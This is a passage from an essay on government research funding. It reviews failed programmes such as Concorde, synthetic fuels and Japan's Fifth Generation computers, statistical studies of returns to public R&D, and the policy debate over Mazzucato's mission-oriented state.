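American policy is closest to gradual control, mostly because officials have dealt with one problem at a time. This is the easiest of the three positions to defend, since it keeps the companies' skills and allows for mistakes. It would be easier to defend if Congress decided what the military may demand from an AI company and what the company may refuse. Judges are now working this out from purchasing laws that Congress wrote to guard against sabotage.

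## Programmes that failed and industries that firms began alone

Computers, chips and the Internet all received public money early and later became large industries. But people study these cases because they succeeded, which makes them weak evidence that the money produced the industries.

Suppose a government backs 100 technologies and 10 become industries, while private investors back 1,000 and 100 become industries. The success rate is 10 percent either way, so public backing has not improved a technology's odds. Yet a historian who examined only the government's 10 winners would find that public money came first every time. Ruttan's and Leung's histories have this weakness.

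The failure of programmes that had plenty of public money would show that such money is not sufficient, and a large industry that started without it would show that it is not necessary.

| | Became a large industry | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Large public support at the start | Integrated circuits, the Internet | Supersonic airliners, synthetic fuels, Japan's Fifth Generation computers |
| Little public support at the start | Synthetic dyes, electric light, cars | Private failures, most of them forgotten |

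Historians know least about the private failures, because a small firm that goes bankrupt seldom leaves many records.

### Concorde and the American supersonic airliner

By the late 1950s several air forces had supersonic jets, and many engineers expected airliners to follow. But supersonic aircraft need thin, swept-back wings, which give poor lift at take-off and landing, and they burn far more fuel. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde together. Passengers and cargo could make up only about 6 percent of its weight, compared with 20 percent for a Boeing 747.

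Britain backed Concorde to rescue its aircraft industry after the Comet crashes, and France backed it to depend less on American technology. A British committee had expected development to cost between £78 million and £95 million and airlines to want 500 of the larger model by 1970, according to San José State University. The manufacturers' development costs came to £1,126 million, according to Hansard (1981), the record of the British Parliament. Inflation explains part of the difference.

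Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But the airlines that held options to buy it all dropped out after the 1973 oil shock raised fuel prices, according to the London Review of Books' *Love That Bird*. Only 14 entered service, and BAE Systems' *BAC Concorde* reports that British Airways and Air France needed considerable subsidies to buy them. By the end of 1979 the British manufacturers had spent £368 million on building the aircraft and received £147 million, so sales covered only 40 percent of production costs and none of the development cost. By the end of 1980 the British public had paid a net £849 million, or about £120 million for each of the seven aircraft that British Airways flew.

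Britain came to regret Concorde but could not easily leave the project. The agreement was an international treaty with no exit clause, and France could have sued. *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage* notes that Britain had itself persuaded France to sign. There were also jobs to protect in Bristol, a centre of Concorde's construction. Tony Benn, who helped to secure the small production run in 1974, represented a Bristol constituency.

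President Kennedy announced an American competitor in June 1963. He told Congress that the government might redirect or end the project if engineers could not overcome the technical problems, if the economics were poor, or if sonic booms disturbed the public too much. A sonic boom is an explosive noise that people hear along the whole supersonic part of an aircraft's route. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the book *Advice and Dissent*, finds that all three problems had occurred by 1969.

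Boeing had won the contract with wings that would swing out for landing and back for fast flight, but the machinery was too heavy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the project, then accepted a design that weighed 750,000 pounds, more than twice the original limit. The heavier aircraft's sonic boom would also have been about 50 percent stronger than those the FAA had tested over Oklahoma City in 1964. In that test, the city was exposed to eight booms a day for five months, and only 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with them.

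President Nixon commissioned two reviews in 1969 and continued the project, although both were unfavourable and one recommended ending the contracts. Kennedy's conditions had no effect because they left the decision to officials who wanted the aircraft. Congress, which had to approve the funding, ended the project in 1971 after a campaign by scientists and environmental groups. The last Senate vote was 58 to 39, and HistoryNet reports that the debate was mostly about whether the airliner made economic sense. The United States had spent nearly $1 billion without finishing a prototype, but it avoided production losses like Concorde's.

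### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

After oil prices rose sharply for the second time in a decade, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980. The public body would help companies make substitutes for oil and gas from coal and from shale, a rock that yields oil when heated. Germany had run much of its war effort on fuel made from coal, so the main doubt was about cost. Congress nevertheless set production targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. It allotted $88 billion, of which a little under $20 billion was available at once.

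In Resources for the Future's *The Death of Synfuels*, the economist Hans Landsberg called the synthetic fuels corporation's first target of 500,000 barrels a day wholly unrealistic. Nobody had built a plant that made 50,000 barrels a day, and each would have cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion. The ten plants needed would have cost $35 billion to $45 billion, about twice the money available at first. Landsberg thought the corporation should have aimed to learn how well the processes worked, but its managers saw themselves as investment bankers and judged applicants mainly on creditworthiness.

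Oil prices began to fall in 1982, and companies abandoned their projects. Congress cut the corporation's funds by nearly half in 1984, and in December 1985 President Reagan signed a law to abolish it the following April. Under the original act, the corporation was to last until at least September 1992.

The Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which turns coal into gas, was a technical success but lost money. GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1985) found that it met its performance targets, but low gas prices made it unprofitable. In August 1985 its owners defaulted on a $1.54 billion loan that the Energy Department had guaranteed. The department kept the plant running and sold it in 1988 to subsidiaries of an electricity cooperative, as GAO later reported. By 2009 the government had received $380 million from a share in the plant's revenue, according to *DOE Receives $57.2 Million in Revenue Sharing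 Agreement* (2009). The owner, Dakota Gas, puts the total recovery at $1.3 billion, including tax credits it gave up and revenue from the years of public ownership. Even on that figure the government lost money, since it waited up to 25 years for repayment.

The programme had some value as insurance, even though it turned out not to be needed, because oil might have stayed expensive. But a few plants of different types would have shown what synthetic fuel cost, and the country could have built more if it needed them. The corporation's price guarantees were also cheaper insurance than the Great Plains loan, because the government paid nothing unless a plant produced fuel.

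### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982, two years after its successful joint research on chips ended. Japanese firms had caught up in large computers by following IBM, and the ministry now wanted them to lead. Eight electronics companies sent researchers to a new institute in Tokyo. The ministry spent about 54 billion yen, roughly $400 million, over ten years, hoping for computers that could reason, translate and hold a conversation.

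The institute committed itself to logic programming. A logic program gives the computer facts and rules rather than steps to carry out in order. One such rule is "A is a grandparent of C if A is a parent of B and B is a parent of C". The computer searches for answers that follow from the facts and rules. The order of the search often does not matter, so in theory many processors could work on different parts of it at once. The institute designed special computers for this, the largest with about 500 processors, and measured their speed in logical steps per second.

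The machines worked, and the last of them reached roughly the lower end of the speed target, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them. Makers of ordinary processors sold far more chips, so they could afford to improve them constantly. Researchers elsewhere also found efficient ways to run logic programs on ordinary computers. If a special machine starts out five times as fast as an ordinary one, and ordinary machines double in speed every 18 months, the lead disappears in about three and a half years (1.5 × log₂ 5). That may be little longer than the special machine took to design.

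The software was disappointing too. To make so many processors work together, the researchers adopted a language in which a program chose one rule and could not go back to try another, so it lost much of the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive. People also had to write the rules by hand, as they did for expert systems. Computers later learned to translate and converse well by using neural networks.

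The ministry ended the project on schedule, gave the software away and paid for two more years of work to adapt it to ordinary computers. The project had trained many researchers and cost less than half of what DARPA committed to Strategic Computing. Private investors in America also lost money on specialised AI computers in the same decade, so the project is weak evidence that officials choose technologies worse than investors do.

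### Why failing projects survive

In *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991) examined six American programmes: the supersonic airliner, synthetic fuels, communications satellites, the Space Shuttle, solar cells and the breeder reactor, which is meant to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. Linda Cohen told Anne Michaud in a newspaper interview that only the satellites had been worth their cost. She counted solar cells as a technical success and the other four as failures. Early spending on a technology provides information about whether it will work, and she considered these four failures because officials did not change course when that information was bad, not because the programmes lost money.

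The breeder reactor is Cohen's clearest example. In the 1960s uranium seemed scarce and demand for electricity was growing fast. By 1975 neither was true, but the government kept trying for another eight years to build a demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee. The plant had subcontractors all over the country. As its estimated cost grew, the government cut smaller research projects that might have been useful later.

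Noll (2003), in *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era*, explains that politicians find it harder than companies do to cancel a project, because cancelling a public project means lost jobs and failed investments. Politicians also avoid backing several competing designs, because the firms that lost could blame the government. Small projects are easy to cut, so scientists have a reason to propose large ones. In Cohen's words, they make a project "big enough that it becomes a monster in its own right".

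The supersonic airliner fits this account well. Its main supporters in the Senate were Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson of Washington State, where Boeing was based. They chaired committees that controlled billions of dollars, so they could reward or punish other senators. After a vote in 1967, Magnuson boasted that he could have persuaded half of the project's 19 opponents if he had needed them. The Transportation Department later sent each member of Congress a map of the subcontracts that every state could expect. The economist George Eads responded with a map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they would get back.

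Synthetic fuels fit the pattern less well, since Congress closed the corporation six years early. But it had finished few plants, so few workers and towns depended on it. The verdict on solar cells is also out of date, because Cohen saw no large industry at the time of the interview and there is a very large one now. The six programmes were mostly big attempts to create commercial products, so we can't use them to estimate how often public research fails in general.

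### A portfolio should contain failures

Supporters of public research reply that failures are normal when a government takes risks. Suppose it funds 20 projects at $10 million each, and each has a 10 percent chance of producing benefits worth $300 million. On average, two projects succeed and 18 fail, and the government gets $600 million in benefits for $200 million. There is also a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) that all 20 fail. A critic could therefore list many failures even from a programme that was well worth funding.

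The reply depends on officials stopping failures early. If they let each failed project grow until it has cost $40 million, the expected total cost of the 20 projects is $740 million and the programme loses money, even though it chose the same projects. This is why Concorde and Clinch River are hard to defend as parts of a portfolio.

*From Industrial Policy to Innovation Strategy* (Gerstel and Goodman, 2020) recommends ten principles to the US government, including "Take risks and tolerate failures". One of its examples is a pair of search projects meant to compete with Google, for which the European Union approved €120 million of German aid and €99 million of French aid in 2007 and 2008. The aid was small compared with the $2.1 billion that Google spent on research in 2007 alone, and both projects soon closed. According to the Cato Institute's *R&D Boondoggle*, supporters of a programme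 may be reluctant to allow many failures because opponents will use them as evidence against the whole programme. Managers then have a reason to choose safe projects, which firms might have paid for anyway.

### Dyes, electric light and cars

Several large industries started without a government research programme. In 1856 William Perkin, an 18-year-old chemistry student in London, tried to make the malaria drug quinine from a coal tar chemical and got a purple dye instead. His father and brother helped him set up a factory, which was selling the dye within about two years.

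German companies soon took over the industry. BASF spent about 18 million marks of its own over 17 years before it could sell synthetic indigo in 1897. But Adolf von Baeyer, who first synthesised indigo, was a professor at a state university, and such universities trained the companies' chemists. Germany's patent law of 1877 also protected the firms' new processes. Firms paid for development and the state paid for much of the science, so the industry resembled the modern drug industry more than a purely private one.

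Thomas Edison's electric light had less public help. Investors, including partners of J. P. Morgan, paid for the research, and in 1882 Edison opened a power station in New York's financial district. He still needed patents and the city's permission to lay cables under the streets. Private companies then wired the cities but left out most of the countryside. In 1935, when the federal government began lending money for rural lines, only about one American farm in ten had electricity.

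Karl Benz built a petrol-driven car in Germany in 1885 with private money, and Henry Ford's company started in 1903 with $28,000 in cash from its investors. Cars needed public roads, but most of the better roads came later. Americans already owned more than three million cars when Congress passed its first large programme of aid for roads in 1916. However, Ford's factories used interchangeable parts, which the US Army had paid to develop decades earlier.

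Public research programmes are therefore not always necessary, though all three industries used something that governments provided. Private money was probably enough because inventors could start selling within a few years. Fashionable women, Wall Street offices and rich motorists paid high prices for early versions, much as the Air Force later did for transistors. Companies could also keep more of the return. Mowery contrasts semiconductors, where new firms sold most of the new devices, with American chemicals and electrical machinery before 1940, where large companies were important in both research and sales.

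These examples are weaker evidence about computers or space launch. An early rocket had no rich private customers, and nobody could sell part of a reactor to pay for the rest. The three industries also began when governments paid for little research, so there were few alternatives to private money.

### What may separate the failures from the successes

About a dozen well-known cases cannot confirm any explanation of why some programmes succeeded and others failed, but one possibility is competition between suppliers. The American military bought transistors from many firms and required that more than one firm could supply the same part. Boeing and Lockheed competed for the supersonic airliner with designs alone, and after Boeing won, the FAA relaxed its requirements each time the company missed them. Gerstel and Goodman report that Japanese industries did best abroad where competition at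 home was fierce, and that the trade ministry had once discouraged Honda from expanding its car business. But the NSF's Internet backbone succeeded with a single contractor, and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation failed although companies proposed several different technologies.

It may matter more whether a customer needs the product enough to pay for it and is free to refuse it. The Air Force needed small, reliable circuits for its missiles. Airlines were free to refuse Concorde and did, and the Fifth Generation computers had no obvious customer. A government cannot easily create such a customer by decree, as the Pentagon found with the Ada language and the VHSIC chips. Even real users may not be enough for a programme to succeed, since France's Minitel had millions of them.

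Successful programmes may also be easier to stop. NASA could drop Rocketplane Kistler from its cargo programme, while a treaty tied Britain to Concorde. But officials with the power to stop projects can also stop good ones. Noll thinks the government cancelled its work on broadcast satellites and solar cells too early, once some firms began to lose out. A review panel had good reasons to doubt the Whirlwind computer in 1950, but ending the project then would have stopped its work on magnetic memory.

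## What statistical studies find about public research spending

Economists have compared large numbers of places, industries and companies to estimate what public research money achieves on average, which famous successes and failures cannot show. The main difficulty is that officials favour promising fields and places with good laboratories, which would probably have done well anyway.

Comparing funded fields with others can overstate the effect of public research spending, because the funded fields might have grown faster anyway. Suppose patents grow by 40 percent over ten years in the fields that a government funds and by 10 percent in other fields. If the funded fields would have grown by 30 percent without the money, it added only 10 percentage points, not the 30 that the comparison suggests. Careless comparisons can also understate the effect. In 2009 Congress raised research budgets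 in response to a recession, which might make it look as if research spending harmed the economy.

Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which an event or a rule gives some recipients extra money for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The other recipients then show roughly what would have happened without the extra money. Azoulay and colleagues used the cutoffs in NIH's grant competitions this way in a study linking medical research to drug patents.

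### Wartime contracts and later technology clusters

The Second World War provided an unusually large natural experiment. In *America, Jump-started* (2020, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2023), Gross and Sampat collected the records of Vannevar Bush's wartime research office and identified more than 3,000 patented inventions that it had funded. They divided the country into clusters, each covering one broad technology in one county. They then measured the share of each cluster's 1941 to 1948 patents that the office had funded, and compared the clusters' patenting from 1930 to 1970.

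The office wanted to win the war, so it had little reason to favour places with good commercial prospects. It put its main radar laboratory at MIT, for example, although Boston was not a centre of electronics. MIT had a few scientists who knew about microwaves, and it was close to an airport and the sea, where they could test equipment.

Before the war, patenting grew at similar rates in clusters that later received a lot of money and those that received little. But by 1960, a cluster with twice the wartime share of another had about 20 percent more patents, relative to pre-war levels, and by 1970 it had about 30 percent more. Gross and Sampat also compared the most heavily funded clusters with those that had no wartime patents, and estimated a difference of 40 to 60 percent in 1970, depending on the method.

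The effects of five years of wartime spending were still growing 25 years later, because new firms started up in these clusters and existing ones moved in. Gross and Sampat conclude that the wartime work brought together enough skilled people and companies to attract more. The wartime contractors do not explain the growth, since most of it came from other firms and from patents that did not cite the wartime inventions. Later government money does not explain it either, since the effect was about as large in clusters that received little of it.

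The study's main weakness follows from this explanation. If a company moves its laboratory from Ohio to Massachusetts, the gap between the two places grows but the country gains no inventions. Patenting did fall in the clusters with small wartime shares, so some of the growth elsewhere may have been patenting that moved from them. To check whether the country as a whole gained, Gross and Sampat compared American patents with British and French ones. After the war, American patenting in the most heavily funded fields grew over 40 percent more than foreign patenting did. That suggests a national gain, although Britain's secrecy about its wartime electronics may have exaggerated the American lead.

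The whole effect came from counties that were already among the top 5 percent for patents in the 1930s. The wartime contracts therefore strengthened existing centres of invention, and there is little sign that they created new ones.

### Does public money replace private money?

Public money crowds out private research if it pays for projects that firms would have funded themselves, or if it bids up the pay of scarce scientists. It crowds in private research if early results make further work worth funding for firms. Lower private spending is not always a bad sign. For example, SEMATECH's members probably spent a little less because they shared work.

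In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) estimate that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research in an industry or firm leads to 5 to 6 percent more privately funded research there, an effect called crowding in. ITIF (2019) quoted a slightly lower estimate of 4.3 percent from an early draft.

In the published version (2025), Moretti and colleagues use data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French firms. To separate cause from effect, they rely on changes in defence research budgets, which rose sharply in several countries after the terrorist attacks of 2001. For example, if aircraft makers usually receive 30 percent of a country's defence research money, a war that adds $100 million to that budget should bring them another $30 million, whatever their commercial prospects. They then check whether private research rises in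 the industries that should have gained most.

The percentages can mislead because their value in dollars depends on how much the government and firms were already spending on research. If the government pays $20 million and firms pay $100 million, a 10 percent increase in public money costs $2 million and brings in about $5 million from firms. If the government also pays $100 million, the same percentage increase costs $10 million but still brings in about $5 million.

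The main weakness of this evidence is that countries that spend more on defence research usually buy more weapons too. Firms may increase their own research because they expect large orders, as Texas Instruments did with its first integrated circuit. In that case, procurement caused part of the increase attributed to public research spending. Moretti and colleagues also found that public research in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad, so a government that pays for defence research may also help its rivals.

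### Returns across the whole economy

The economist Matt Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that studies of a single programme may not tell us much about public research in general. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) therefore estimate how American research spending affects the productivity of all private business, meaning output relative to the labour and equipment that firms use.

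One study covers the research budgets of five US agencies and their predecessors from 1947 to 2019: the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, NIH and the NSF. The researchers found 257 large yearly changes and read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to learn the reason for each. They excluded 46 changes made in response to the state of the economy, such as the 2009 stimulus. Most of the others had a longer-term purpose, such as matching Soviet missiles or curing cancer. The researchers then tracked the economy for 15 years after each change, allowing for earlier trends in productivity, share prices and other conditions.

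After an increase in civilian research budgets, productivity hardly changed for several years, then rose slowly. An increase large enough to raise the government's stock of research by 1 percent eventually raised productivity by about 0.2 percent. The number of researchers rose after three to eight years, and the numbers of valuable patents and new science doctorates rose after about seven or eight.

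Part of the productivity gain came from roads, schools and other public works that expanded at the same time. After removing an estimate of that part, Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate that civilian research returned between 140 and 210 percent a year. Their preferred figure is 171 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 107 to 222 percent. At that rate, each dollar's worth of useful research knowledge raised national output by $1.71 a year. An earlier version of their paper, *The Returns to Government R&D*, gave a range of 150 to 300 percent.

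These returns are very high. For comparison, Fieldhouse and Mertens cite estimates of 55 percent for private research, including its benefits to other firms, and about 12 percent for public infrastructure. They suggest that basic research may explain part of the gap between public and private research. It receives 34 cents of each federal dollar for civilian research, but only 6 cents of each dollar firms spend on research. This fits Nelson and Arrow's argument that firms leave valuable basic research undone.

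But the evidence depends heavily on the late 1950s and early 1960s, when budgets for space and science grew fastest, and is much weaker without them. Much else was changing in America in those years, and no statistical adjustment can allow for all of it. Without NASA's budgets in the data, the estimated return is still about 160 percent, but the confidence interval runs from 62 to 401 percent.

*Directed Innovation Policies and the Supermultiplier* (Ciaffi, Deleidi and Mazzucato, 2026) applied different methods to American data from 1947 to 2018 and also found that public research had strong and lasting effects on output. Both teams studied the same country over nearly the same years, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

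### Why the defence results differ

Fieldhouse and Mertens could not establish whether defence research affects productivity in the long run. Their estimates were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, with very wide margins of error. These results are too imprecise to rule out a benefit to the civilian economy.

Secrecy may keep some defence research from civilian firms. Defence money also pays for different work: at its peak, as much as 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went to development, while extra civilian money went more to basic and applied research. Fifteen years may also be too short to capture the effects of research. ARPA's network started running in 1969, so a study that followed it for 15 years would have ended in 1984, more than a decade before most businesses and households went online.

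The results on crowding in also differ. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that each extra dollar of government-funded civilian research knowledge was followed by at most 20 cents more from private firms. After an extra dollar for defence, private firms' stock of knowledge was 85 cents higher about five years later, but then fell until it was as much as 88 cents lower than it would otherwise have been. Moretti and colleagues may therefore have measured the early part of an effect that later reverses, at least in the United States. Fieldhouse and Mertens also confirm that defence research money tends to come with weapons orders, since the military's stock of equipment rose by up to $1.88 for each dollar of research.

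### What a billion dollars might return

The estimate of 171 percent does not mean that a billion dollars brings in $1.71 billion every year for ever, because research goes out of date. American government statisticians assume that public research loses about 16 percent of its value each year. Fieldhouse and Mertens also discount future gains at 7 percent a year. The total value today of the extra output from $1 billion of civilian research is then

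$1 billion × 1.71 ÷ (0.07 + 0.16) ≈ $7.4 billion

The calculation assumes that the next billion spent on research yields as much benefit as the average billion spent since the war, and that the benefits begin as soon as the research is done. The table shows how the answer changes with some of the assumptions.

| Yearly return | Discount rate | When benefits begin | Value of extra output |
|---|---|---|---|
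| 171% | 7% | At once | $7.4 billion |
| 107% (bottom of the confidence interval) | 7% | At once | $4.7 billion |
| 222% (top of the interval) | 7% | At once | $9.7 billion |
| 171% | 3% | At once | $9.0 billion |
| 171% | 7% | Five years later | $5.3 billion |

Even the lowest figure is several times the cost. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite similar estimates of $7.60 per dollar from the Congressional Budget Office and about $8 from Andrea Gazzani and colleagues. The extra output goes to the whole country, and the government gets back only what it collects in tax. To keep the stock of research at its new level, the government has to replace the 16 percent that goes out of date each year. Collecting about 9 cents of each extra dollar of output would cover this (0.16 ÷ 1.71), or about 11 cents if it also pays 3 percent interest on the original billion. Federal taxes have usually taken a larger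 share of output than that.

By the same calculation, cancelling $1 billion of civilian research would reduce future output by about $7.4 billion, assuming that cuts and increases have equal and opposite effects. About a third of the 257 budget changes were cuts, but Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated a single effect for cuts and increases. The loss might be larger, because a laboratory that loses its staff cannot easily get them back, or smaller if officials cut the weakest projects first.

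Tania Babina and colleagues, whom Fieldhouse and Mertens cite, studied cuts directly and found that universities produced fewer publications and high-technology start-ups after losing federal grants. Over a longer period, Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute between a fifth and a quarter of the slowdown in American productivity after the 1960s to slower growth in public research. Arnaud Dyèvre, using data on individual firms, put the share at about a third. A government that cuts research saves money immediately, but the losses take years to appear and may not be measurable until after it has left office.

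### The space race

People who want large public research programmes often cite NASA's spending in the 1960s. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) tested whether that spending made the places that received it more productive, and found only modest economic effects.

NASA gave contracts to companies that already had useful skills, and those companies might have grown without the contracts. Kantor and Whalley therefore needed a measure of space skills that did not depend on NASA's choices. They searched American patents from before 1958 for the Soviet space technologies described in declassified CIA reports. This identified the industries in each county that happened to have the right skills when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. They then used manufacturing records from 1947 to 1992 to compare these industries with others.

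Kantor explained in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that employment, output and capital grew 35 to 50 percent more in the favoured industries than in others. But neighbouring industries and counties did not benefit, and the favoured firms grew larger without becoming much more productive. Each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general.

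The 30-cent figure is uncertain, since Kantor and Whalley estimated $1.60 in their 2023 draft, more than five times as much. Their conclusion that the space programme did no better than ordinary government purchases is more dependable than either number, because it holds in both versions. In the draft, they compared the $1.60 with estimates of up to $2 for other spending.

These results seem to contradict Fieldhouse and Mertens, who found that increases in NASA's budget alone raised national productivity about as much as other civilian research did, but the two studies measure different things. Kantor and Whalley compare counties, so they cannot detect a benefit that reaches every county equally. If NASA's early orders for integrated circuits made the circuits cheaper for every buyer in the country, comparing Los Angeles with Chicago would miss most of the gain. Kantor and Whalley also left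 out universities, NASA's own laboratories and all industries other than manufacturing, and they describe their estimate of technological spillovers as a lower bound.

A national study can detect such benefits, but there was only one space race, and we cannot observe how the United States would have developed without joining it. We therefore have fairly good evidence that Apollo did not transform the local economies that built it, but much weaker evidence about its effect on the country as a whole. Kantor attributes the local result to the programme mostly combining and speeding up existing technologies. The small role of universities supports this explanation, as they accounted for only 1.7 percent of the people working on NASA's programmes in 1965.

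### Small grants and open competitions

Much smaller programmes are easier to study, because officials often rank the applicants. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compares firms ranked just above and just below the cutoff for a grant from the Energy Department's Small Business Innovation Research programme. The programme gives young companies a first grant of about $150,000.

In *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, a 2014 draft, Howell found that an early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of attracting venture capital, from 10 to 19 percent. The grants also led to more patents and revenue, and helped most where companies had trouble raising money. Howell thinks they worked because they paid for prototypes, and doubts that investors simply took a grant as a sign of quality.

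A larger second grant had almost no measurable effect. Howell reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that nearly 40 percent of the first-round winners did not apply for it, and that those who did tended to be weaker. A first grant can help a company find out whether its idea works. If the idea works, private investors may fund the next step, and the companies that still need public money are often those that investors have turned down.

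The comparison may miss crowding out. If an investor backs a grant winner in place of a similar company that just missed the cutoff, the winner gains but total investment stays the same. There is some evidence of wider benefits, though. In a review of the small-business programmes, Cohen et al. (2026) conclude that Energy Department awards can also prompt innovation by other firms in related fields.

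How officials describe what they want may matter as much as how much they spend. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied two kinds of Air Force competition that ran at the same time. In conventional competitions, the Air Force specified the technology it wanted, sometimes very narrowly. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* quotes one request for a way to "Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In open competitions, which began in 2018, companies could suggest any technology they thought the Air Force might use.

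Within each competition, the researchers again compared winners with applicants that narrowly lost. Companies that won open awards later attracted more venture capital, took out more patents and won more ordinary defence contracts. The conventional awards had none of these benefits, but their winners became more likely to win further awards from the same programme.

Open competitions may not suit every purpose, because an air force that has to repair an ageing radar needs someone to solve that problem even if the solution has no other customer. The open programme is also young, and many military technologies take longer than a few years to enter service. Still, the result agrees with the history of the integrated circuit, which came from companies' own ideas. The Air Force will be able to gather more evidence, since Congress has renewed the small-business programmes through fiscal 2031 and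 new competitions opened in spring 2026 (Clouse, 2026, *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization*).

### Why an average cannot show who founded an industry

The studies measure how much patents, private research, output or productivity changed, on average, when public spending changed. People who say that the state founded the computer industry or the Internet are making a different claim, that one particular industry would not exist, or would have appeared much later, without the government.

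Very different outcomes can produce the same average. Suppose 100 technology clusters receive public money and their patents rise by 27 percent on average. Every cluster may have grown by 27 percent, in which case the money helped everywhere but created nothing new. Or three clusters may have grown tenfold while the other 97 did not change, in which case the money may have founded three industries and had no effect elsewhere.

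Of these studies, Gross and Sampat's work on Middlesex County, Massachusetts, which includes MIT and Harvard, comes closest to a claim that public research spending started a technology cluster. The county's communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell when the contracts ended, and by 1965 had reached more than ten times their pre-war level. The American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* suggests that Route 128, the cluster of technology companies outside Boston, probably would not have developed as it did without the wartime money.

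That reading is reasonable, but the statistical estimates do not prove it. Middlesex already produced more patents than other Massachusetts counties before the war, and no other county had the same universities but no radar laboratory. To judge what would have happened there without the laboratory, we need the kind of evidence historians use, such as whether investors had refused to pay for the work and whether anyone else was close to the same invention. The guess that Purdue was six months from its own transistor is rough evidence of this kind, which an average across hundreds of clusters could not provide.

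## What governments should do: the policy dispute

Most economists accept that governments should pay for basic research, even if they distrust industrial policy. They disagree about whether governments should also choose technologies, finance companies and take a share of the profits. The economist Mariana Mazzucato argued for all three in *The Entrepreneurial State*, a short 2011 publication that she later expanded into a best-selling book.

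### Mazzucato's case for missions

In *The inclusive entrepreneurial state*, Mazzucato (2022) argues that the American government created new markets by paying for applied research as well as basic science, lending money to young companies and buying early products. Mazzucato rejects the view, which underlies Arrow's case for funding research, that the state should only correct market failures. The iPhone relies on the Internet, satellite navigation, touch screens and voice recognition, which all drew on public money, but Apple's shareholders received most of the profit.

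Mazzucato wants governments to choose "missions", such as cleaner energy or better health care, and pursue them through research grants, loans and purchases. Many of these projects will fail, so she also wants the public to share in the gains from those that succeed. She does not claim that the state invented the iPhone. In *One swallow does not a summer make*, an article for the British innovation foundation Nesta, she credits Apple with brilliant development work but complains that a 600-page biography of Steve Jobs never mentions the public money behind that work.

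### Luck or design

Mingardi (2015), in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, answers that Mazzucato mistakes luck for design. The American government paid for the ARPANET without planning the commercial Internet, so the Internet is no evidence that officials can pick winners. A founder of FingerWorks, whose touch technology Apple used, had an NSF scholarship as a student, but so did about 2,000 others each year. Mingardi adds that Western governments' spending grew from about 10 percent of national income to more than 40 percent during the twentieth century, so some of that money was bound to reach successful inventors.

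This objection is strong against missions but much weaker against public research. If useful results come unplanned, a government has good reason to fund many researchers and let them follow their own ideas, as Nelson argued. Mingardi's other main example is the Industrial Revolution, when the British government paid for little besides defence and debt. That example is less relevant today, because technologies like the ARPANET could not have been built with the student's equipment that William Perkin used to discover a dye.

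*Questioning the Entrepreneurial State* (Wennberg and Sandström, 2022) collects work by 30 scholars, much of it about policy failures. Swedish biogas and ethanol schemes lost public money, and Chinese wind farms produced little electricity. Another chapter found that Swedish research grants to small firms had no statistically significant effect on the firms' staff numbers, sales or profits. Official evaluations of such programmes in Sweden were nearly always positive, but most did not measure what the programmes had achieved.

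Wennberg and Sandström want governments to remove barriers to new firms instead of supporting chosen technologies. They say politicians prefer support because the firms that receive a subsidy will defend it, while each taxpayer loses too little to object. Removing a barrier angers the firms it protects, and the firms that would benefit may not exist yet.

The failures that Wennberg and Sandström present correct Mazzucato's emphasis on successes, but they are a selection too. One chapter of the book argues that European subsidies for renewable energy did little good for the economy or the environment. That is hard to accept for solar power, because German demand helped make panels cheaper for the rest of the world. They also praise Swedish tax breaks for home computers, even though these favoured a particular technology.

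The most damaging criticism of missions comes from economists whose work Mazzucato builds on. Wennberg and Sandström quote Dominique Foray, Mowery and Nelson, who wrote in 2012 that the Manhattan and Apollo projects "are not the right models" for problems such as climate change. Each project had one technical goal, and the government was its only customer. Cleaner energy needs millions of households and companies to change what they buy, and no agency can order them to.

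### Grants or purchases

Mowery concludes that research money alone is rarely enough to spread a technology. In computing, users invented many of the best applications, so as more people got computers, they found more uses for them. The United States also let in cheap foreign hardware, while European and Japanese governments protected their computer makers. That protection kept prices high, slowed the spread of computers and held back local software industries. American energy programmes have lacked both steady research budgets and systematic support for early buyers.

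American Compass, a conservative think tank, wants the government to be a "collaborative first customer". It blames the loss of the American flat-screen industry on the lack of such help. Researchers at Westinghouse developed an important type of liquid-crystal display with military funding in the 1970s, but American computer companies preferred to buy screens from East Asia, where governments supported the manufacturers. By the time American Compass wrote, all the world's factories for these screens were in East Asia.

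The think tank goes too far when it claims the government picked the winners for most digital technologies. Texas Instruments invented the integrated circuit, but the Air Force had preferred a different replacement for separate transistors. Government purchasing worked in that case because the Air Force could switch when a company offered something better. Purchasing also works only if the product has a real use, which VHSIC chips mostly lacked. Where the state is a minor customer, a guaranteed price like Germany's solar tariff may help more than purchasing, though officials can easily set it too high.

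### One funding agency or several

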